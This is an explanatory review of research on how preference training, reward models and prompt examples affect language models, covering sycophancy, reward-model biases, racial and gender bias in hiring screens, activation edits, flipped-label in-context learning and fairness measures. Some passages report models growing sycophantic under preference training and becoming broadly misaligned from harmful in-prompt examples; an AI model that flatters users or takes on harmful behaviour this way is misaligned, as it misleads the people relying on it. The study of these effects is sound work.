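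change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among the answers that agree and the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees with the user half the time, and close to zero when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects them. Preference training should therefore increase sycophancy most on questions where the starting model's answers were close to evenly split. If the starting model corrects the user 99% of the time, a reward gap of ln 1.5 in favour of agreement raises the rate of agreement only from 1% to about 1.5% with β = 1.

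The direction of the change is harder to predict, because an average of exponentials gives a lot of weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every correction has a reward of 1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 99 in 100 have a reward of 0 and one, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 10, so agreeing answers average only 0.1. A model that starts evenly split and trains with β = 10 becomes slightly less sycophantic, agreeing 48% of the time. With β = 1, it agrees 99% of the time, nearly always with the charming answer, although a comparison of average rewards would suggest that it should agree less than before.

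In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and that they predicted which way the models' behaviour moved. They also derived the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty for agreement.

A reward can favour sycophancy even without human raters who like to hear that they are right. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three language models rank answers according to the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward to each model's rankings. The reward fitted to Gemma 3's rankings still favoured sycophantic answers, while the one for Qwen3 was roughly neutral and the one for GPT-OSS penalised them.

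### Tastes the raters don't share

A reward model can also pick up preferences that its raters don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

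The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of tests, where chance would give 50%. The reward models disagreed most on vagueness and jargon, more than half the time. They disagreed least on lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. The reward models and people both chose the flattering answer about half the time, while the commercial judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

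To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. This very slight preference may exist only because experts' answers tend to be both better and more technical. The training data doesn't show whether people chose an answer for its jargon or for its content, so the reward model learns to use jargon as a shortcut. In the rewritten pairs, where the content stayed roughly the same, people on average slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model gave higher scores to answers that had them (+0.36).

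The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs with the rewritten answer labeled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Social bias can also pass from human preferences through a reward model into a generator. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced this in a video generator. Two large collections of human preferences about images strongly favoured pictures of white people and also leaned towards one gender. Reward models trained on these collections had the same biases in a stronger form. Tuning the video generator with a reward model that favoured men or women made it show more people of that gender. Tuning also made a character's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which made the videos look better but also made the stereotypes more consistent. Probably few of the people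 who chose the images they liked best thought their choices would affect who appeared in videos.

### Open and hidden racial bias

Post-training reduces racist output when race is openly the subject. But in a 2024 *Nature* study of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues found that models that no longer showed racial bias when a prompt stated someone's race still showed it when only the person's dialect suggested their race.

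*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" was related to a word such as "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training cut the rate of biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where random matching would give 50%, it raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%.

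Sun and colleagues think the post-trained model has stopped seeing "black" as a reference to race when the context leaves this open. If it takes the word as a colour, nothing triggers the caution it has learned about race. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%. When they made it clear that they meant colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as for the ambiguous words.
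- They copied the internal activity for the two words into a question that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. In a smaller Llama 3 model, activity from the post-trained version pointed towards colour, while activity from the base version was almost evenly balanced.
- They replaced the activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white". This lowered the smaller model's rate from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in the early layers.

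However, their explanation makes the increase from 64.1% to 91.4% weaker evidence that the model became more prejudiced. If the model reads "black" as a colour, matching it with guilt or weapons may reflect colour symbolism, as in "black mark", more than associations with Black people. With names, which clearly refer to people, the model leaned slightly against the stereotype. On the other hand, the rate was still 71.2% after the researchers had pushed the model towards race, which is harder to attribute to colour symbolism. The increase does show that post-training can make an ambiguous word less likely to trigger caution.

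In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) avoid the problem of ambiguous words by giving 14 models everyday moral dilemmas that either state a person's gender and race or hide them in a logic puzzle with only one solution. The models switched to an option that harmed the person 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to work out the person's identity. The gap remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles. They conclude that models behave well partly because an explicit label looks like a fairness test.

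That may be true, but the change affected every group, including men and white people. A model that becomes harsher towards everyone after solving a puzzle isn't clearly discriminating. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, moved the other way. The study also didn't include base models for comparison, so we can't tell whether preference training is responsible.

Some disparities persist after post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise that models expressed when prompts gave a person's demographic group and occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised these scores but left the groups in much the same order, with a few exceptions.

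### Hiring tests that favour women and Black candidates

In most recent tests, models that screen job applicants disfavour white men. If post-training only covered up old prejudices, the models should still favour white men.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a standard test in which two résumés differ only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Leading models showed almost no bias when instructed not to discriminate. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and sometimes an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women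 over men.

The models also showed bias when an otherwise anonymous résumé mentioned an alumni group at Morehouse College, where most students are Black, instead of one at Emory University. In their written reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding grounds for these decisions.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., February 2026) automated the search for such hidden biases. One language model suggests attributes that might matter, and another writes two versions of each application that differ in that attribute. The researchers then check whether the model under test decides differently between the two. They want biases that the model's reasoning doesn't mention, so they discard an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

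The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In six of them, all 22 detected gender biases favoured women and all 21 race or ethnicity biases favoured minorities. These counts exclude the seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which openly discussed demographic factors much more than the others. The 43 results are not all independent, since four of the gender biases came from testing gender in slightly different ways on one model and one task. The effects were also modest, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and the counts leave out any bias that the models did mention.

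*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports exceptions. Most models scored non-white candidates up to 2.03 points higher when the job advertisement used inclusive language. But when the advertisement used coded language about fitting in, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white ones. A company that tested Mistral with one advertisement could therefore misjudge how it would score candidates for another.

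These results seem to contradict the dialect studies, in which post-trained models gave lower ratings to people who wrote in African-American English. Both can be true, because training may have taught models to respond favourably to a familiar sign of race, such as the name DeShawn, while they can still treat a dialect as bad writing. An employer who used such a model might therefore favour one Black applicant with a polished résumé and mark down another for an informal cover letter.

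### Is it overcorrection?

Arcuschin and colleagues hypothesise that developers train models to avoid unfair results for marginalised groups, and that the models overcorrect. They say a clean test would have to either compare a base model with its post-trained version or vary the job. The hiring task used only software engineering, so researchers could check whether models also favour women for jobs that people associate with women, such as nursing.

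Three months later, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, reported an experiment that did most of this. They compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, using made-up candidates for 177 occupations. They report that post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The percentages sound enormous because the original effects were tiny. Converted into differences in hiring rates, and set beside the same paper's summary of experiments with human employers, the results look like this:

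| Candidate, compared with an otherwise identical one | Base models | Post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black rather than white | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Post-training clearly widened these gaps, as the overcorrection hypothesis predicts. But in this test the base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates on average, so training had no prejudice against them to overcorrect. In hiring regressions for ten base models, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) also finds only small race effects, some favouring Black candidates and some not.

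Much of the increase may also be unrelated to fairness training. The base models hardly responded to anything in the applications, including the qualifications. After post-training, they weighted qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as heavily. The weight on being female rose to about 5 times its earlier size, the weight on being Black to slightly more than that, and the penalty for disability to 2.5 times. A model that learns to do the task will respond more strongly to every detail, including ones it should ignore. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only a little influence, and disability lost some. Overcorrection could account for the extra increase for women and Black candidates, but that extra increase is much smaller than the full 396%.

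The results for disability help test the hypothesis, because a general push to help marginalised groups should have helped disabled candidates too. Wang and colleagues think the training data neglects disabled people. In the safety part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, 4.6% of examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Material that argues for disabled people's equality is 34% rarer than the equivalent for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that models favour groups whose equality is defended in their training data, but the evidence covers only three groups in one model's data. That data is also from supervised fine-tuning, and we can't tell from comparing base and post-trained models how much preference training added.

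Post-training had fairly uniform effects on gender and race across occupations, except that the female advantage grew more in better-paid occupations and, to a lesser extent, in larger ones. The models were evidently doing more than matching women to jobs that people associate with women.

The direction could still change with the contents of the application. When the candidate's work experience was missing, post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black people and disabled people. The models seem to have given these candidates more credit for listed qualifications while assuming less about any the application left out. Post-training can also affect age bias differently from race and gender bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, the penalty for being over 40 roughly doubled after post-training in one model, GLM 4, while its race and gender effects hardly changed.

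Favoring women and Black candidates over equally qualified applicants is unequal treatment in the sense used here, though some people will see it as a fair correction for discrimination elsewhere, and researchers disagree about whether to call it a bias. The advantage is also accidental, since no employer chose its size or decided that disabled applicants should not get one.

### Changing the preferences on purpose

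None of these hiring tests can show how much of a model's bias comes from its raters, because nobody knows exactly what the raters preferred or why. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this problem in September 2026 by adding a known amount of bias to a set of preferences.

In their task, a model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two jobs. Women make up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The original preferences came from language models and matched the gender stereotype 52% to 58% of the time. The researchers flipped each counter-stereotypical preference with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If 55% of the preferences match the stereotype at first, a probability of 0.4 raises this to 73%, and a probability of 1 raises it to 100%.

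Five ordinary reward models trained on these preferences each picked the better of two answers to 2,000 prompts, and language models were then fine-tuned on the chosen answers. The more biased the preferences, the more often the finished model recommended jobs by gender. The biased preferences were only about jobs, but the model also more often suggested the film that the person's gender tends to prefer.

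In this experiment, the preference-trained model learned the systematic error in its labels, much as an ordinary classifier would, so the old intuition about labels held. It also repeated the error on a new subject.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried a reward that was less able to learn the bias. They scored each answer on 89 criteria drawn from Claude's constitution and used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. One criterion measures whether the model would treat an otherwise identical person from another group differently. It doesn't measure which group benefits, so the reward has no direct way to learn the stereotype that women should be nurses. With this reward, the finished models changed little, however biased the preferences were.

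The comparison somewhat favours the criteria. The researchers fitted the criteria-based reward to half as many of the biased job preferences, along with unbiased preferences from three other tasks, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on the biased preferences alone. The model can also still learn a prejudice that correlates with one of the other criteria. But limiting what a reward can express is sensible, and it fits the earlier finding that a student copies only the errors it can represent.

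### Prompts and internal edits

A company that uses a finished model can't redo its preference training. The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, but the 12% gaps appeared despite them. Asking for written reasoning seems to help a bit, since Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps of 3% to 5% on the same résumés when the models reasoned first. However, reading that reasoning is a poor way to detect the bias that remains.

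Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity. They found the direction that best separates, for example, prompts about Black people from prompts about white people. For each new application, they then replaced the activity v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, scaled to a length of one, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, every candidate ends up at 2, and the rest of the activity stays the same.

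This usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also worked for the résumés with college affiliations, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. Deleting race from an application, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails because other details act as proxies for race. The edit does better because it also acts on what the model has inferred from those proxies. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than half a percentage point for Gemma 2 and Mistral, but by 1 to 3.7 points for Gemma 3.

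Cruder edits can do much more damage. Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, repeatedly removed every direction from which a simple classifier could predict gender, then asked the model to describe people in various occupations. About 95% of the descriptions contained none of the 20 personality words he looked for, such as "confident" or "caring". The study is small, but Karvonen and Marks also found that setting the directions to zero, instead of to the midpoint, could leave Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

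The two studies of internal activity reduced bias in opposite ways. Karvonen and Marks hid race from the model, while Sun and colleagues made race more visible to it. This makes sense if the problems are different. In the hiring test, the model detects race, and this affects its decision. In the word test, it fails to detect race and so doesn't apply what it has learned about stereotypes. But a real application can involve both problems, and an edit that fixes one could make the other worse. Neither study ran both edits on both tests, which would be a fairly easy way to find out.

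Either edit requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. They can still take their own job advertisements, send the model pairs of applications that differ only in name, college or writing style, and count how often the decision changes.

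## Do examples in a prompt work like training data?

A company that can't retrain a language model can still put labelled examples in the prompt, which looks a lot like training a classifier on a very small dataset. If the two worked the same way, wrong labels in a prompt would, for example, do about as much damage as wrong labels in training data, and the order of the examples would hardly matter.

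### One task with four kinds of labels

Many of the experiments use SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews in which each sentence is either positive or negative. Suppose a developer has enough of these sentences to train a classifier that gets 95% of new ones right. The table shows what would happen if the developer kept the sentences but changed the labels. (The 95% is invented.)

| Labels in the examples | What a classifier learns | Accuracy on new reviews |
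|---|---|---|
| Correct | The usual task | 95% |
| Random, by coin toss | Nothing about sentiment | 50% |
| Flipped | To call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive" | 5% |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative | The usual task with new names | 95%, after translating the names |

An ordinary classifier's labels are arbitrary codes, so it starts with no association between "positive" and praise. Labels chosen by coin toss are also much worse than the random label errors discussed earlier, which left most labels correct.

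A language model has already learned what "positive" means and can usually classify a review's sentiment without any examples. Its answers could therefore depend on the labels in the prompt or be unaffected by them.

### Early results

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that language models performed almost as well when the examples in a prompt had random labels instead of correct ones. They tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks. In some cases, examples with only wrong labels still gave more than 90% of the benefit of correctly labeled ones.

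Other changes lowered scores more. The drop was often 3 to 16 points when the example sentences came from unrelated text, and 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show a model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples consistently contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 came fairly close to behaving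 like a trained classifier. Large models also performed much better than small ones when the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar". *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports that size has the same effect on how other models respond to flipped labels.

Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. With flipped labels, accuracy fell as low as 31% in the original models but never clearly below 50% in the tuned ones. Instruction tuning made the models rely more on the usual meanings of the labels. It also made them better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", with accuracy rising by nearly 10 percentage points in the smallest model.

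Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to reverse this effect of instruction tuning. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on prompts in which arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, so a model could learn the task only from the examples. The models then followed flipped labels 26 to 34 percentage points more often, although none of the new training data contained flipped labels. This roughly restored the rate from before instruction tuning, but on average the models still followed flipped labels only about half the time. The smallest model also got 6 to 7 points worse at tasks with ordinary labels.

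### Labels matter more than accuracy shows

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth argued in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect of random labels because they measured only whether the top answer was right. If a model's confidence in the correct label falls from 95% to 60%, its accuracy stays the same.

Kossen and colleagues therefore measured the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the correct label. For the largest Llama 2 model on SST-2, random labels lowered the average by 0.51, equivalent to a fall in probability from 90% to 54%. This drop grew with the number of examples, and larger models were more sensitive to random labels. Min and colleagues mostly used 16 examples and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and both choices probably made labels look less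 important than they are.

Kossen and colleagues also gave models a task that could not have been in their pretraining data. They asked the models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the researchers. Nearly all did better than chance after seeing examples, so they must have learned something from the labels.

With flipped labels, even fairly small models came to follow the examples more often than not. But their predictions remained less confident than with correct labels, and this gap stopped shrinking as the prompt filled up. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but didn't close the gap. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples can't fully overcome what a model learned in pretraining. That is a reasonable reading of the curves, but these models accepted only short prompts, so the researchers couldn't test hundreds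 more examples.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Most of these results make sense if examples can help in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify the task, such as judging sentiment, and then relies on what it already knows. In task learning, it learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples.

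Random labels leave recognition intact, because the prompt still contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative". Flipped and meaningless labels require learning. Pan and colleagues found that larger models and more examples improved learning but not recognition. This explains why Min and colleagues, who mostly tested small models on familiar tasks, saw so little effect. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the two processes depend on different attention heads (components that move information between words). Removing one set severely impaired recognition, while removing the other mainly reduced accuracy.

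Some researchers compare in-context learning to Bayesian inference, and a small example with invented numbers shows how one rule could produce all four results. Suppose the model considers only two readings of the labels, the usual one and the flipped one, and starts out 10,000 to 1 in favour of the usual one. If each example is 9 times as likely under the reading it fits, then

odds of the usual reading = 10,000 × 9^(correct examples − flipped examples)

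With 16 random labels, about 8 support the labels' usual meanings and 8 support the reverse, so the odds in favor of the usual meanings stay at 10,000 to 1 and accuracy hardly changes. Flipped labels lower those odds to about 1.5 to 1 after four examples and 1 to 6 after five. "Foo" and "bar" have no usual meaning, so the odds between their two possible meanings start at 1 to 1, and a single example moves them to 9 to 1.

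We can explain why random labels lower a model's confidence by adding a third reading, in which the labels are unrelated to the text. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a capable model might detect this and imitate it. An ideal Bayesian in this example would switch to the flipped reading after five examples and become more certain with each new one. But real models usually need more examples to switch, and in Kossen and colleagues' tests they stopped improving.

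### Flipped labels since 2025

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models can't learn flipped labels from a few examples. Llama 3.1 8B got 90.4% of SST-2 reviews right without examples, 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, which is close to chance under either the original or the flipped labels.

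His conclusion probably depends on stopping at eight examples, because the effect of flipped labels was still growing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model eventually followed flipped labels on financial news, but only after many more examples than it needed to take on a persona. That difference is plausible, since the web contains many different characters but very little text in which "positive" means negative.

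Model size also seems to matter less than the early results suggested. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave up to 32 examples to seven models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and all seven learned flipped labels to some extent. But they measured improvement over a prompt with no examples, so a model could improve and still follow the flipped labels less than half the time. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model followed flipped labels on some tasks when it reasoned step by step.

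Fine-tuning is still the more reliable way to override what a model has already learned. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used the task of determining whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When the "yes" and "no" labels were swapped, prompting with examples worked very badly. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the fine-tuning data also had examples in the prompt.

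Examples override some expectations more easily than others. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures altered to contradict what they had learned in training. Without examples, the models sometimes named the colour they expected. After 16 examples, they gave almost all the probability to the colour in the picture and were still about as accurate on normal pictures. The examples only had to get the model to rely on the picture, which already contained the answer, whereas nothing in a film review suggests that "positive" should mean negative.

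### When a definition competes with the model's own idea

Companies often use familiar words in their own way, though they rarely ask a model to swap "positive" and "negative". One website may call a comment toxic only if it attacks a group, while a gaming company may use the word for any disruptive behaviour. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how well nine models could adapt to the definitions behind five sets of labelled comments.

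Given only the name of the category, the models agreed with the labels 80.3% of the time. Adding the definition raised this to 82.0%, and adding four examples instead of the definition raised it to 81.5%. Across the prompts, the models corrected only 34.8% of their original mistakes. They corrected 20.8% of the mistakes they had made with more than 90% confidence.

Even wrong definitions affected how many comments the models flagged. With narrow definitions of hate speech from other datasets, the share of comments flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition from gaming, it was 13 points too high. But the definitions barely changed how the models ranked the comments. The models rated a toxic comment above a harmless one about 87% of the time without a definition and about 86% with the right one. A definition therefore seems to move the cutoff between toxic and harmless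 more than it changes the ranking.

The models' average reported confidence was 87% with no definition and between 85% and 91% with the wrong definitions, which is a problem for companies that use a model's confidence to catch errors.

Casanova and colleagues suggest prompting a model to describe in its own words what makes a comment toxic, then comparing its answer with the company's definition. Models whose answers matched more closely tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The test is easy to run, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace checking a sample of the model's labels.

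Some of the persistent errors may also be due to mistakes by the people who labelled the comments. One of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the right ones (82.6% versus 82.0%), so the labels may not follow the right definitions closely.

### Order, frequency and familiar words

A prompt can also bias a model even when every label in it is correct. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering four examples from SST-2 could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. Developers training a classifier usually shuffle the examples and don't think about their order again.

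Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three habits:

- The model favours the label that appears most often in the prompt. A trained classifier does this too, though usually after seeing far more than four examples.
- It favours the label of the latest examples. After three positive reviews and one negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favours words that were common in its pretraining text. On a task with equal numbers of articles on 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

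Kossen and colleagues found a related effect when they switched from correct to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round. The prompt contained the same number of each, but the models' predictions tended to follow whichever came last.

The correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, called *contextual calibration*, needs no extra labelled data. The developer keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the new review with something that has no content, such as "N/A". A model with no bias should give "positive" and "negative" 50% each. In their example, it gave "positive" 61.8%. The developer then divides the model's probability for each label by its probability for the empty input:

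corrected score = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a new review a 60% chance of being positive. The corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction moves the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made the results depend less on the choice of examples.

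Calibration applies the same correction to every review, so it can remove a general preference for one label but not a bias that depends on the input. If a model rates reviews in African-American English as more negative than the same reviews in standard English, calibration moves the cutoff for both but doesn't change the gap between their scores.

### Who appears in the examples

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested whether the people in the examples affect how a model treats different groups. In one test, GPT-3.5 read census records and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. These are the results with different examples in the prompt:

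| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Women predicted to earn over $50,000, relative to men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 41% |
| Half women, with equal numbers of high and low earners | 73.1% | 65% |
| Only women, with equal numbers of high and low earners | 73.3% | 68% |
| Only women, all low earners | 72.3% | 67% |

Without examples, the model predicted a high income for women 41% as often as for men (last column). Most of the improvement came from adding any examples at all, although Hu and colleagues stress the benefit of using examples from the disadvantaged group. Going from half women to only women in the examples added just 3 points.

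Training a classifier only on women would be a strange way to make it treat men and women equally, because it would learn nothing about how men's incomes differ. A language model has already learned associations with both sexes, and the examples may adjust them. The last row, where every woman in the prompt had a low income, doesn't fit the explanation that examples of successful women correct a stereotype.

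Hu and colleagues also changed the sex in the examples and nothing else. With examples of women only, the relative rate was 71%, and relabelling them all as men lowered it to 59%. With examples of men only, relabelling them all as women raised the rate from 51% to 59%. This is good evidence that the model responds to the stated sex itself, although it comes from one set of examples for each sex.

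When the researchers instead changed the incomes, labelling every woman in the examples as a high earner, the model predicted high incomes less often, especially for women, and the relative rate fell from 71% to 51%. This is puzzling because Zhao and colleagues found that models favour the most common label, so we would expect the opposite. A developer therefore can't assume that examples of high-earning women will raise the incomes a model predicts for women, and needs to test the examples with the model that will use them.

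### Harmful examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples can make it harmful in general. In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) report that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that whether examples in a prompt work like training data depends on how the prompt presents them. Misalignment rose when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour for the model to continue, but not when it presented them as material to consult. This held for different sets of harmful answers, new questions and several prompt formats. Some models were much more susceptible than others, and the effect also depended on who appeared to have written the messages.

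The persona view explains this difference better than the idea that examples simply work like training data, which would predict much the same effect from the same harmful text in both cases. Harmful answers are evidence about the model's own character if it has apparently just given them, but about somebody else if they are in a reference document. This resembles the fine-tuning experiment in which training on insecure code did less harm if the user had asked for such code. A company that pastes old conversations into a prompt should therefore make clear whether the model is meant to continue them or only read them.

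### The same facts in a prompt and in fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning and compared the results. They used invented facts so that the model couldn't know the answers from pretraining.

One test gave a model sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The model then had to pick the right name from four when given only the description. It was nearly always right with all the sentences in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, even though random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names that had come at the end of sentences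 in training, whatever the question.

Putting the premises in the prompt also worked much better than fine-tuning on them for simple logic. For example, the model had to infer from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance here, perhaps because some correct conclusions resemble sentences in the training data.

In a larger test, the researchers took a network of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the words with made-up ones. The documents stating these facts repeated some of them, and a prompt containing only about an eighth of the documents generally worked better than fine-tuning on all of them. But the prompt's advantage nearly disappeared for kinds that the documents mentioned only once. Fine-tuning could also reverse some facts, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer.

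The two tasks differ, which explains why these results seem to conflict with the finding that fine-tuning copes much better with flipped labels. The invented facts didn't contradict anything the model knew, so it only had to combine them, which it can do well when they are in the prompt. With flipped labels, the model has to give up a meaning that pretraining reinforced many times. A company with an unusual hiring policy might therefore do well to put the policy in the prompt if it is new to the model, and to consider fine-tuning if it contradicts common practice. Neither study tested hiring, so this is an extrapolation.

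Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They put the training data in a model's prompt, asked the model to write out reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data often did better than one given the facts in its prompt. This may help explain why an earlier model learned to answer in German as Pangolin from descriptions alone, since its training data contained many rewordings of the same fact. But the added sentences come from a language model, so if the original data concerns real people, a developer has to check what the model concluded about them.

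## Do fairness measures made for classifiers still apply?

Fairness measures for classifiers compare how decisions, such as which applicants get an interview, differ between groups. Language models now make some of these decisions, and the measures still apply to them, with the same mathematical conflict between measures. They are much less useful for judging a general-purpose model as a whole, because the same model may screen résumés, grade essays and write stories.

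### Three kinds of equality

Suppose a model selects applicants for a job, and we know which applicants are really qualified. Researchers commonly check for three kinds of equality:

- *Equal selection rates.* The model selects the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates.* Unqualified people have the same chance of selection in each group (the false positive rate), and qualified people have the same chance of rejection (the false negative rate).
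- *Equal meaning of scores.* People with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that a "yes" is right equally often in each group. The share of "yes" decisions that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV.

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct, and that having high-risk ratings that were right equally often for both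 groups made some inequality in error rates unavoidable.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's argument rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified (or, for COMPAS, that reoffends). An example with two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 20%, shows where the equation comes from. In both groups, the model misses 30% of the qualified people, and 70% of the people it selects are qualified.

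| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 350 | 140 |
| Unqualified and selected | 150 | 60 |
| All unqualified | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

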